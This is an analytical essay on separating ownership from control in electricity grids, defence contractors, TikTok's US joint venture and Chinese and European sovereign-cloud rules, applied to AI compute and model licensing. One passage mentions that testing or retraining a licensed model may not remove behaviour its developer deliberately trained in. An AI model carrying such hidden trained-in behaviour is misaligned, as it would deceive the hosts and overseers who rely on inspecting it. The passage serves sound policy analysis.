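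Regional operators now run the grid and markets for more than 60% of American electricity supply, according to *Incorporating Environmental Concerns into Wholesale Electric Markets* (James, Jones and Hardwick, 2023). The think tank R Street (2019) describes these operators as neither government agencies nor ordinary businesses.

Formal independence has not ended the criticism. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control* (2024) argues that the procedures for changing industry rules obstruct innovations that could challenge incumbent companies and their technologies. Advisory committees are one route for incumbents' influence. As early as 1999, an association of independent power producers warned that these committees often made the real decisions. A board of part-time directors may have little basis for rejecting a technical proposal that the industry's engineers have worked on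 for a year.

Utilities also have influence over a grid operator because they can leave it. In a 2002 case about PJM, the operator for the mid-Atlantic region, a federal appeals court held that FERC could not make utilities give up their legal right to propose rate changes or require them to get its approval before withdrawing from PJM. An operator that expects a large utility to withdraw its lines has a reason to avoid decisions that would cost that utility money.

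Defenders can reply that the board still makes the final decision, that FERC reviews changes to the operator's tariff, and that members have knowledge the board needs. In 1999 some participants had the opposite complaint, that independent boards were unresponsive and accountable to no one, and committees were meant to correct this. These are good reasons to consult members, but they don't justify giving incumbents enough votes to stop a proposal from reaching the board.

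### The three European models

The European Union's electricity directive, last recast in 2019, makes full ownership separation the standard model. A company that controls power generation or supply may not control a transmission operator, hold voting rights in it, appoint its directors or own a majority of its shares. The same ban applies to a transmission operator's owner that wants to enter generation or supply. A small stake without votes or appointment rights remains possible, much like a passive stake under Order 2000. A state that owns both businesses can comply by putting them under separate public bodies.

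Governments may choose one of two alternatives only if an integrated company already owned the network in September 2009:

| Model | Owner of the lines | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership separation | A company without control of generation or supply | The owner |
| Independent system operator | The integrated company | A separate company that decides on access and investment |
| Independent transmission operator | A subsidiary of the integrated company | The subsidiary, under special safeguards |

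The independent system operator resembles the American model, but the integrated company must also finance the investments that the operator plans and the regulator approves, or let someone else finance them.

The independent transmission operator is a ring-fenced subsidiary. France uses this model for RTE, the grid company in which the power producer EDF has a majority stake. The subsidiary must own its network and employ its own staff. It cannot borrow employees from the rest of the group or share the group's offices, computer systems or auditor. The group's generation and supply subsidiaries may not hold shares in it.

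A supervisory body represents the parent and other shareholders. It decides on financial plans, borrowing and dividends but has no say in running the network day to day or preparing its ten-year investment plan. The directive's strict independence rules apply to at least half of its members minus one. On a body of twelve, only five would have to meet them, and the other seven could be the parent's own people. The body can protect the parent's investment, so the limits on its powers matter more than its composition.

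Most of the subsidiary's senior managers must have had no job or business relationship with the rest of the group for three years before their appointment. The others must not have done management or similar work there for at least six months beforehand. After leaving, managers may not work for the rest of the group for four years. Their pay may not depend on how the rest of the group performs. These limits stop managers from favouring the parent to win a quick promotion, but they make it harder to recruit experienced people.

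The supervisory body appoints a compliance officer, subject to the regulator's approval. The officer may attend all relevant meetings, inspect any office without notice and obtain all necessary data. The officer reports regularly to the regulator, including on investment plans, and must tell it if the parent votes down or delays an investment due within three years. The regulator can then order the investment, invite outside investors to bid for it, or make the subsidiary accept new capital. Under these rules, a parent like ASX, which its regulator criticised for putting shareholder returns ahead of resilience, would have less freedom to underfund the network.

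Every transmission operator needs certification from the national regulator. If a person from outside the EU would gain control of the operator, the regulator must refuse certification unless the operator complies with the separation rules and the change would not endanger the energy security of the country or the EU. The regulator must also obtain the European Commission's opinion and give it great weight.

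### Connection and equal treatment

Even on a separated network, users need access rules for when capacity runs short. European transmission operators may refuse access only if they lack capacity, and they must give reasons. They may not refuse to connect a new power station merely because the network might become congested later.

FERC's Order 888 required utilities to share cuts in transmission service proportionally among comparable firm users. Suppose a line's owner has booked 600 megawatts and its competitors 400, but damage limits the line to 800. Each booking is cut by 20%, leaving the owner with 480 megawatts and the competitors with 320. In 1999 a federal appeals court limited FERC's power to apply such cuts to a utility's own retail customers, a decision FERC read narrowly. The dispute shows how an equal-treatment rule can fail when the network owner has a separate duty to its own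 customers.

Generators with a right to connect can still wait years to use it. American grid operators long studied applications one at a time in order of arrival, so speculative projects delayed those behind them. In 2023 FERC ordered operators to study applications in groups and require larger deposits. The same problem could arise with compute, since a lab that expects a shortage has reason to reserve more chips than it will use.

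### Effects on costs, prices and investment

Steve Cicala (2022) studied the gradual spread of market-based dispatch across the United States from 1999 to 2012. In this system, a market, usually run by a regional operator, determines which power stations produce and when. He compared hourly data on demand and individual stations with an estimate of how each area would have operated without a market, and found that production costs fell by about 5%. Much of the gain came from more trade between areas. The estimate combines the effects of the new market and the change of operator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the operator's independence. It also covers only production costs, and producers may have kept part of the savings.

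Results on prices are less favourable. Toru Hattori and Miki Tsutsui (2004) examined 19 wealthy countries from 1987 to 1999 and found that separating generation from transmission did not necessarily lower prices and might have raised them. It is difficult to attribute price changes to separation because many reforms were recent and governments often changed several rules at once.

Klaus Gugler, Margarethe Rammerstorfer and Stephan Schmitt (2013) studied investment in 16 European countries over roughly the decade to 2008. They found that ownership separation and compulsory grid access increased competition but reduced investment, because the savings from running generation and the grid together were lost. Wholesale markets and free choice of supplier increased investment. An integrated company can plan a power station and its connection together, whereas separate companies each risk building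 their part and finding that the other was never built.

Discrimination by network owners is hard to measure. Records cover how much power crossed a line but not how much more could have crossed it, and customers who fear retaliation rarely complain. The case for separation is therefore stronger on the incentive to discriminate than on measured benefits for consumers.

### Where the comparison with AI compute fails

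A cloud company with its own AI lab has the same basic conflict. A rule like Order 889 could bar the lab's staff from seeing how much capacity competing labs have ordered, whether or not the company has a monopoly.

An independent regional operator is a poorer fit for AI compute. A power station that cannot use the local grid usually has no alternative, but a lab that Amazon turns away can ask Microsoft, Google, Oracle or a smaller provider. These providers may all be full, and moving a large workload takes time, but they compete for customers and build new data centres partly to win them. An operator that allocated capacity for all of them would replace much of that competition with a single decision-maker, and it would need to know every company's expansion plans.

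Electricity is also nearly uniform, because a megawatt-hour delivered at a given place and time is the same whoever produced it. By contrast, ten thousand chips with fast connections in one building can train a model that the same number scattered across twenty sites cannot, and software written for Nvidia's chips may need extensive changes to run on Google's. A regulator would need separate terms for several products before it could tell whether two customers had received equal treatment. Entergy's sudden discovery of 1,700 megawatts suggests that even a simple measure of capacity can be disputed.

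Grid owners and cloud companies also face different investment risks. Regulated grid owners can normally recover approved costs from their users, and Order 888 let utilities seek compensation for investments that lost value when wholesale customers left. Cloud companies generally build at their own risk, though long leases and advance orders may cover part of it. If a new rule made them share chips they had bought for their own labs, they might order fewer unless they received compensation or could charge more.

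The European ring-fenced subsidiary avoids some of these difficulties because it leaves rival networks separate. A cloud division could have its own staff, a compliance officer with access to allocation decisions, and managers who cannot move straight to the group's AI lab. The division would still need a rule for dividing chips in a shortage, such as the proportional cuts under Order 888. Full separation would take the lab out of the group, as a proposed American law on cloud companies would do.

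## Limiting a foreign parent's control: defence proxy boards, China's cloud rules and TikTok

A government may want a foreign company's capital or technology without letting it make decisions. The United States lets foreign parents own defence contractors but gives much of the parent's power to American directors. China has required American cloud companies to work through Chinese operators. At TikTok's American joint venture, the Chinese parent ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm that selects videos for users and 19.9% of the shares.

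### Special security agreements and proxy boards

A company needs a security clearance before it can work on classified American contracts. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. That power can come from contractual arrangements as well as from shares.

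The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees these contractors, sets conditions according to how much power the foreign investor has. In examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a contractor needs only a board resolution when a British investor has 10% of the votes and no right to a board seat. When a Danish company has 25% and a right to board seats, the contractor needs a security control agreement, which brings outside directors onto the board. If the foreign parent effectively owns or controls the contractor, the main options are a special security agreement and a proxy agreement.

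Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps its votes and appoints one or two "inside directors", who take part in business decisions but may not see classified information without authorisation. The board also has three outside directors, all American citizens with security clearances, and one or two cleared executives. The outside directors therefore hold three of the five to seven seats, which is not always a majority. They and the cleared executives also form a security committee, which excludes the inside directors and oversees classified and export-controlled work. The contractor may still need a government finding that its access to the most sensitive material, such as top secret information, would not harm national security.

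A proxy agreement removes the parent's representatives from the board. Three proxy holders cast the parent's votes, sit on the board and alone elect the other directors. They must be American citizens living in the United States, with no previous involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the parent. The parent's consent is necessary for only five kinds of decision:

- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
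- pledging its shares as security
- merging or reorganising the company
- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy

In return, the contractor can work with all categories of classified information. A voting trust works nearly the same way, except that the parent also transfers legal title to the trustees.

Ordinary board rules still let a parent company replace independent directors. ASX Limited, for example, can do so at its clearing subsidiaries because it votes the shares. A proxy agreement removes this power from a foreign parent, but the parent remains the owner and can block a sale of the business.

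According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, outside directors and proxy holders must enforce the agreement and act in the company's best interests in a manner consistent with American national security. The company's interests and national security can conflict, for example when a profitable project with the parent's engineers would risk exposing a restricted design. Brower and Capito (2025) note in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that an outside director can be hard to remove because the director may complain to the government about improper control. This protects directors who resist the parent, but it can also keep poor directors in place.

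The agreements restrict the parent's votes and its contact with the contractor. A communications plan covers email, telephone and video calls. Under a special security agreement, the security committee sets the notice the parent must give for routine business visits. Proxy companies have no category of routine visits. The contractor reports on its compliance every year, and either agreement expires after five years.

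A proxy company must also have the organisation and finances to operate independently of its parent, which is not required under a special security agreement. An American model host that could offer only its foreign parent's models would struggle to meet this condition, no matter how independent its directors were.

In 1996, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed these arrangements in *Defense Industrial Security*, which describes them as compulsory for majority foreign-owned contractors that wanted a security clearance. The GAO examined the controls at 13 of the 54 companies with such an arrangement. The arrangements let parents do legitimate business with their contractors, and most were not designed to protect unclassified export-controlled information. Today's security committees oversee that information too.

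### China's cloud licences

China classes data-centre and cloud services as value-added telecommunications, which require a licence. Its rules limit foreign investors to a combined 50% of most companies that hold such licences. Getting a licence has been the larger obstacle. China did not promise to open data-centre services when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its regulators have generally refused these licences to companies with foreign shareholders, with exceptions for some investors from Hong Kong and Macau. Since 2006, regulators have barred Chinese licence holders from lending or leasing their licences to foreign investors.

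Amazon and Microsoft entered China's cloud market by supplying technology to Chinese companies that held the licences. Sinnet operates Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data operates the one in Ningxia. A subsidiary of 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure in China. In 2017, Sinnet agreed to buy the physical equipment of the Beijing region for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million at the time. Amazon said that it had kept its intellectual property, and that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of the technology.

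Customers sign their contracts with the Chinese operator and need accounts separate from those for Amazon's or Microsoft's global cloud. The operator runs the data centres and answers to the Chinese authorities. Amazon and Microsoft develop the software and decide which new services to offer in China, where some arrive late or never. The operator can decline to install an update, but it would struggle to write a replacement for software on that scale. If its American supplier withdrew, existing services might run for some time while unrepaired faults accumulated.

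In April 2024, China announced pilots that removed the foreign ownership limit for data centres and several other services in Shenzhen, Hainan and parts of Beijing and Shanghai. It approved a first group of 13 foreign-invested companies in February 2025 and may have widened the pilots since. A pilot company can be wholly foreign-owned but must register and keep its facilities in the pilot area. The pilots could make a local operator unnecessary, although Chinese law on data and online content would still apply. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have taken over its Chinese cloud from its local operators.

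A company in Guizhou province operates Apple's iCloud storage service for users in mainland China under a similar arrangement. EqualOcean's *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture* reports that industry observers thought TikTok's plan for the United States resembled Apple's arrangement.

### The TikTok joint venture

Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. For a sale to qualify, the President had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app, and that the deal ruled out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controlled. Such relationships include cooperation on a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The law treats a company as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country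 together hold at least 20% of it, compared with 25% in a proposed American law on cloud companies.

The deal closed in January 2026. Fortune (2025) reported the main shareholdings from a staff memo, and the venture confirmed several of them in its announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* (Silver Lake).

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
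| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| Other new investors | 5% |

ByteDance is the largest single shareholder in TikTok's US joint venture (Lv 2026, *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*). ByteDance and the affiliates of its existing investors together hold exactly half. Some of those investors are American, and they need not vote with ByteDance. But a firm with money in both companies loses less than other shareholders when the venture overpays ByteDance for a service.

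The board has seven members, most of them American. Four are executives, one each from Silver Lake, Oracle, MGX and the trading firm Susquehanna, whose affiliate is an investor. The other three are an adviser to the investment firm TPG; Shou Chew, chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business; and Raul Fernandez, head of the technology company DXC, who chairs the security committee. Silver Lake labels only Fernandez independent. A defence contractor under a special security agreement would need three outside directors.

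Oracle hosts American users' data and the algorithm in its cloud and helps the venture check the app's source code. This makes it a supplier, inspector and part-owner of the venture. If Oracle found a serious fault, reporting it could reduce the value of its stake in the venture and put a hosting customer at risk. The venture plans outside audits of its privacy and security programme, which would act as a check on Oracle if the auditors can examine Oracle's work.

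The venture has the final say on content moderation. It also retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data, but ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, as Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports. ByteDance also kept advertising and TikTok Shop, the app's online store, which NDTV Profit's *TikTok To Pay $400 Million To Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* counts among the most valuable parts of the business. The venture's majority-American board does not run TikTok Shop. The head of the store's American operations reports to ByteDance's head of e-commerce, according to an internal chart described in etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026). In early 2026, TikTok Shop told American merchants they would have to use its delivery service and pay a fee for it, but it dropped the plan in February after merchants threatened to leave.

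ByteDance had offered domestic data storage, an independent board and code inspections in 2023 under a plan called Project Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the joint venture is broadly similar, and the key difference is ownership.

### Whether control moved

The President's order of September 2025 found that the venture would control the algorithm, the code and content moderation, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee. The Justice Department took a similar view in July 2026 when interpreting a separate law that bans TikTok from government devices if ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides the app. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that "owned" means a controlling stake, and that a 19.9% shareholder cannot overturn the venture's data protections. It adds that ByteDance did not develop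 the current app because the venture is retraining the algorithm. In August, the White House budget director lifted the device ban in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

The opinion takes its description of the safeguards from a letter by the venture's own general counsel and does not discuss the algorithm licence. Under its interpretation, the 2024 law prohibits only foreign stakes of 20% or more, but the law separately covers companies that a person or company from an adversary country directs or controls, whatever the size of the stake. Masnick (2026) objects in the Techdirt blog post *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again Because 'Owned' No Longer Means 'Owned'* that ByteDance still owns a significant share and that users never had to switch to a new app.

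A former ByteDance employee and two shareholders in TikTok's competitors have challenged the deal in court. Their filing, Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), alleges that the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app and depends on ByteDance's staff and internal software. It also alleges that ByteDance employees receive aggregated data about American users. The venture's general counsel says ByteDance personnel may not directly access data in the secured system. Both could be true, since the filing describes the venture's staff running searches and passing on the results.

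The filing's best evidence is TikTok's own 2024 statement to the same court that new engineers would need years to learn its source code and would need ByteDance software tools that the law prohibited. TikTok was fighting the law and had reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But the deal closed only 20 months later, so either that estimate was too high or the venture still needed ByteDance's help.

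In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on grounds that don't depend on who controls the algorithm. It argued that the challengers had filed too late and lacked standing, as Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*.

In October 2026, Politico reported that American employees still worked with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation, and used its messaging software, Lark. Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) notes that the investigation produced no proof that the Chinese authorities had access to American users' data or controlled recommendations. The public evidence of continued dependence is therefore much stronger than the evidence of misuse. Dependence still matters because the 2024 law prohibits an operational relationship even if nobody has abused it.

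### Control through licensing

ByteDance could sell its remaining shares and still own the algorithm. A share cap limits a licensor's votes at the licensee but not its power under the licence contract. The licensor may be able to withhold new versions, forbid certain changes, restrict which customers the licensee serves or refuse to renew. The venture's announcement does not specify how long TikTok's licence lasts or who can end it, although these terms could matter more than another board seat.

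A licence can also give a shareholder more of a venture's profit than its capped stake would. Suppose a venture has revenue of $1 billion and costs of $600 million before licence fees. A licensor with 19.9% of the shares charges 20% of revenue, or $200 million. It also receives $39.8 million of the remaining $200 million profit. Its total of $239.8 million is about 60% of the $400 million that the venture earned before the fee.

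Whether a licence gives the supplier control depends on how long the licensee can operate without the supplier compared with how long it would need to find or build a substitute. A company that can replace its accounting software in a few months, for example, is not controlled by the software's supplier. The supplier's leverage is also limited because it loses income if it withdraws the licence, and a licensee with millions of customers can bargain hard.

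For AI, the answer depends on what the supplier provides. A model's weights are the numerical values set during training, and anyone with a usable copy of them can run the model.

| Supplied | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|
| Access through an API | The service stops at once |
| A copy of the model weights | The current model can keep running, but no new versions arrive |
| Chips | Installed chips keep working, but expansion, repairs and software updates become difficult |

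A licensor that hands over weights can no longer switch the model off, unless the weights are tied to hardware or software it controls. It can still sue a host that uses the weights after the licence ends. Its main power is that it can withhold the next model, because the host would need the training methods, data, researchers and compute to produce its own. When leading models improve every few months, a host with last year's weights may soon lose customers.

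A model is also harder to inspect than TikTok's software, because nobody can read a model's billions of numerical values the way Oracle's engineers can read source code line by line. A host can test the model and train it further on local data, but neither step is guaranteed to find or remove behaviour that the developer deliberately trained in. Retraining is therefore weaker evidence of independence than the Justice Department assumes in its opinion on TikTok.

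A chip supplier has less influence over daily operations because the buyer owns the hardware. The supplier can still favour other customers when the buyer wants to expand, and it usually controls the low-level software that makes the chips run efficiently. Its government can also block exports against the supplier's wishes.

A rule on foreign control could require these contracts to provide a permanent licence to the current version, the right to modify it, and enough local staff to maintain it. A third party could hold the source code or weights and release them to the licensee if the supplier withdrew. Such terms would bring a licensee closer to the independence that DCSA requires of proxy companies, and would also suit the French and European ventures that run American cloud software under licence. AI labs would have a serious objection, because each extra copy of the weights gives thieves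 another target, and a lab that has granted a permanent licence can no longer cut off a host that lets customers misuse the model.

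## French and EU rules on who may own a sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is, roughly, a cloud service that foreign governments cannot read or shut down. Since 2022, France has capped non-European shareholdings in providers that want its SecNumCloud security certificate. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader framework for the whole EU. Neither generally bans foreign ownership. An American company may own a data centre in Paris outright and rent its capacity to private customers, but it cannot win some public contracts without the right certificate.

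### France's shareholding limits

Both sets of rules respond mainly to an American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018. An American company that receives a valid order under the Act must hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe, as Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) explains. A University of Cologne opinion for Germany's interior ministry reached the same conclusion, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. European governments also fear that American sanctions could force a provider to stop serving a European customer.

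SecNumCloud comes from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Version 3.2, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), has a section on protection from non-European law. It sets these conditions on ownership and boards:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country.
- No single company based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, directly or indirectly.
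- All such companies together may hold no more than 39%.
- They may not have a veto under a contract or the provider's articles, or a right to appoint most of its directors or managers.

ANSSI limits each non-EU company to 24% and all of them together to 39%, much like the CFTC's proposed limits of 20% and 40% for clearing houses. If one American company holds 24%, all other non-EU companies can hold only 15% between them. ANSSI may have chosen 39% because French company law presumes that a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes controls a company if nobody else holds more.

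Foreign shareholders within the 39% limit can still block some decisions. In an ordinary French public limited company, changing the articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so holders with 39% could stop a change without any special veto. For a listed provider, the limits count only shareholders that must declare their stakes under the commercial code, which applies from 5%. Ten unconnected American funds with 4% each could therefore hold 40% without breaching the 39% limit.

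Non-EU shareholders could appoint three of the directors on a seven-member board. SecNumCloud does not require any director to be independent of management, customers or European owners. A French AI lab could own a certified provider outright and fill the provider's board with its own executives.

Private companies can choose whether to seek or use the SecNumCloud certificate, but ANSSI notes that government policy requires French administrations to use SecNumCloud services for sensitive data. A draft rule that France notified to the European Commission includes conditions on providers' capital and voting rights among its safeguards against access by foreign authorities.

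### American software under French operators

Two French ventures offer American cloud technology under rules of this kind. S3NS, which the defence and electronics company Thales controls, runs a version of Google's cloud, and Google reportedly has a small minority stake. S3NS announced in December 2025 that it had obtained SecNumCloud certification. Bleu, which belongs to the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, runs Microsoft's Azure and office software. Its owners designed it to meet the same standard.

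Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu, and its influence comes from the software, as it does in China. SecNumCloud therefore also regulates suppliers. A supplier from outside the EU must not be technically able to obtain customers' data or the records that identify users and administrators. The French operator runs the service from within the EU and checks incoming software on separate equipment. A vetted employee must supervise, in real time, any remote maintenance by engineers the operator has not vetted.

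If these controls work, Google cannot comply with an American order for a French ministry's files because it cannot access them. A French shareholder majority alone would not be enough if Google's engineers still had administrator access.

The operator must also be able to keep the service running if a supplier withdraws, using either its own staff or services available from at least two other companies. But this condition does not require the operator to be capable of developing the software. If Google or Microsoft had to stop sending updates, S3NS and Bleu could keep running for a time but, like the Chinese operators, would struggle to repair or replace the software. The French arrangement therefore protects much better against a demand for data than against a long interruption in the supply of software.

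### The EU's four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for each level.

| Level | Condition on foreign control | Estimated share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A foreign parent may control an EU-based provider | 70% |
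| 2 | A foreign parent may control the provider if safeguards stop it from reading data or interrupting service | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the parent's country | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of its software's development | 1% |

Digital Magazin attributes the estimates to the Commission. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* also gives 1% for level 4, but as a share of public services. If the estimates are right, foreign-controlled providers could compete for about 90% of government data. Their share of public spending could be lower, because the most sensitive systems may also be the most expensive.

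An American company's EU subsidiary could qualify for level 1 if it met cybersecurity standards and kept data and equipment in the EU. Any foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. China has such a rule, so Chinese-controlled providers would probably fail to qualify even for level 1.

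At level 2, the safeguards must also stop a foreign parent from making the provider enforce foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. Staff and technical support must be in the EU. Data from the service must not be used to train an AI system that a non-EU company operates, so an American AI lab could not use a ministry's requests to improve its next model. At levels 3 and 4, staff must be EU citizens.

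The Act would enforce the levels through purchasing rules. Within a year of the Act entering into force, and every two years after that, each member state would identify the public activities that matter to public order and decide whether they need level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A public body would have up to 12 months to change provider if an assessment requires it. It could buy an uncertified service if no comparable certified one exists, if a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

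The criteria exclude hardware at every level. A level 4 provider could run entirely on Nvidia's chips, and an American export ban could prevent it from expanding. This is a large gap for AI compute, since chips are the part of the supply chain Europe is least able to replace.

### How auditors would judge control

SecNumCloud uses percentages, but the Act borrows its definition of control from the EU regulation on the European Defence Fund: the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. The definition has no percentage. Auditors would examine:

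- every direct and indirect shareholder, up to the ultimate owners
- who can appoint and remove directors, and who sits on the board
- the majority needed for strategic decisions, and any shareholder's power to block one
- commercial, financial and other links that could influence those decisions

The EU test can be looser or stricter than the French limits. Suppose an American company holds 45% of a provider and a German company holds 55%. The American stake breaks SecNumCloud's 24% limit, but the provider could pass the EU test if the German owner can make every strategic decision alone. If the American company instead holds 10%, supplies all the software and has lent the provider most of its capital, its stake is within the French limits, but an EU auditor could still find that it controls the provider. The EU test is also harder to predict, because a company can add up its foreign shareholdings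 before it applies but cannot know how an auditor will judge a long licence or a large loan.

S3NS and Bleu might qualify for level 3, which allows software owned by a non-EU company. They would have to block remote interference, submit security-relevant components to source code audits and have a plan for moving to other software. An auditor could still refuse them for depending too heavily on one supplier. Level 4 would be much harder because no non-EU company may have effective control over the software's development, and Google and Microsoft have that control over their own platforms.

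It is less clear how the levels would treat an AI model. A ministry that uses a model running in the United States sends its data out of the EU, which even level 1 forbids unless the ministry explicitly asks for it. Running a copy of an American model on a European provider's servers avoids that problem, but whether level 4 allows this may depend on whether the model's weights count as software. The Act takes its definition of software from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which refers to computer code, while weights are numbers. If weights do not count as software, a level 4 provider could host an American model, but if they do, the developer's control over future versions might disqualify it.

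### Audits and changes of ownership

At level 1, the provider assesses itself. For higher levels, it hires and pays an outside auditor. The auditor may not sell the provider related services for a year before or after the audit, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The national authority where the provider has its main establishment then has 60 days to assess the evidence. Authorities in other member states have another 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle a dispute with a binding decision.

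ANSSI has a larger part in the French procedure. According to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, an evaluation centre does the audit, but ANSSI approves the audit plan beforehand and analyses the findings. In one decision, ANSSI (2025) issued a three-year certification that a service offers protection from non-European law.

A provider can change hands after it has passed its assessment. The EU proposal requires an annual review, and the provider must promptly tell its auditor and the national authority about material changes. ComplexDiscovery points out that buyers may not hear when shareholders, boards or voting thresholds change. SecNumCloud, by contrast, requires the provider to tell customers within a month about any change that could affect its protection from foreign law, and customers can leave without penalty if the provider loses its certificate.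 Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, supports periodic reassessment of certified services and recognised countries.

### Recognition of non-EU countries

The Commission could allow companies from a particular non-EU country to apply for level 3. They would still need safeguards against their parent's interference, and the country would have to meet six conditions:

- The EU has formally recognised its protection of personal data as adequate.
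- Its authorities cannot use their power over a provider to obtain non-personal data in conflict with EU law.
- It has no measures that could force a provider to interrupt service or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise.
- It has no measures to impede providers from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
- Its cloud market is open to EU providers.
- EU providers have equivalent access to its public cloud contracts.

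The United States meets the first condition for companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The CLOUD Act, sanctions and export controls make the next three difficult to meet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has indicated that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels hard to reach, according to Mondaq. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American AI model suddenly became unavailable nine days after the proposal, which made the condition on supplying technology look important.

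The Commission would still make the decision, and could come under pressure in trade negotiations to interpret the conditions generously. Digital Magazin reports criticism that recognition leaves a way in for American companies. Britain, Japan and Switzerland may be easier cases; the Commission discussed its plans with them during the drafting.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's European boards

Microsoft and Amazon have set up European boards. In April 2025, Microsoft announced that a board consisting only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres under European law. It also promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. It said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, where European partners would have the right to use them if necessary.

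Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it separately from Amazon's other cloud regions. Amazon's June 2025 plan included an advisory board of four EU citizens, at least one of them unaffiliated with Amazon, who must act in the interest of the European business. Amazon says the service can keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that authorised European staff have access to a copy of the source code.

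Suppose an American court orders Amazon's headquarters to produce a European ministry's files. If headquarters can obtain them, having European directors at the subsidiary does not release Amazon from its duty to comply. The directors could refuse to help if disclosure would break EU data protection law, but the parent, as shareholder, can replace them. In a German limited company, shareholders can also give the managing directors lawful, binding instructions. An advisory board there normally has only the powers that the company's articles give it. A European board can therefore delay disclosure and alert the local authorities, but it cannot cancel the American order.

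Technical separation offers better protection. If nobody outside Europe has administrator access, and the parent company cannot give itself access through a software update, it may be unable to comply with American orders to disclose data. Customers can also encrypt stored data with keys that only they hold. This helps less with AI because a model normally has to process unencrypted text, although some chips can isolate the text from the cloud operator. Microsoft representatives acknowledged at a French hearing that they could not rule out having to disclose data from Europe under American orders, Tech Times reports.

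An order to stop service raises a different problem, because the European business would need code, staff and the legal right to continue without its parent. Microsoft's backup copies of its code in Switzerland and Amazon's local staff could help. But Microsoft's promise to go to court protects customers only while Microsoft is winning or the order is on hold, and its European partners have not yet had to run the service from the backup code. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Tech Times reports that Microsoft cancelled the account, but Microsoft has denied suspending services to the court itself.

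An American defence proxy agreement would make a subsidiary more independent than Microsoft's or Amazon's board does, because it takes most votes away from the parent company. Microsoft and Amazon keep their votes and, as far as is known, can change their own governance arrangements.

The boards could still help the companies reach level 2, where a board would count as one of several safeguards. A Mondaq article says American companies' European structures might reach level 2 and potentially level 3. Level 3 seems unlikely for a wholly owned subsidiary unless the Commission recognises the United States, since a sole shareholder has decisive influence whoever sits on the board. William Fry observes that the level a provider can reach depends more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering.

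### The case for ownership rules and the objections

Ownership rules can prevent a legal conflict that contracts cannot. An American provider that promises never to disclose a customer's data must break either that promise or the law if it receives a valid American order to disclose it. A European provider with no business in the United States does not face that choice, but one with an American subsidiary might, so the Act would require providers at level 2 and above to keep such subsidiaries legally, technically and organisationally separate.

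For AI, the most serious objection to the rules is that European providers supply too little compute. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the rules could push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot support demanding AI workloads. By the Commission's figures, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three American companies have over 70%. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) adds that European telecoms companies mostly entered the market as partners of American clouds and in effect became their resellers.

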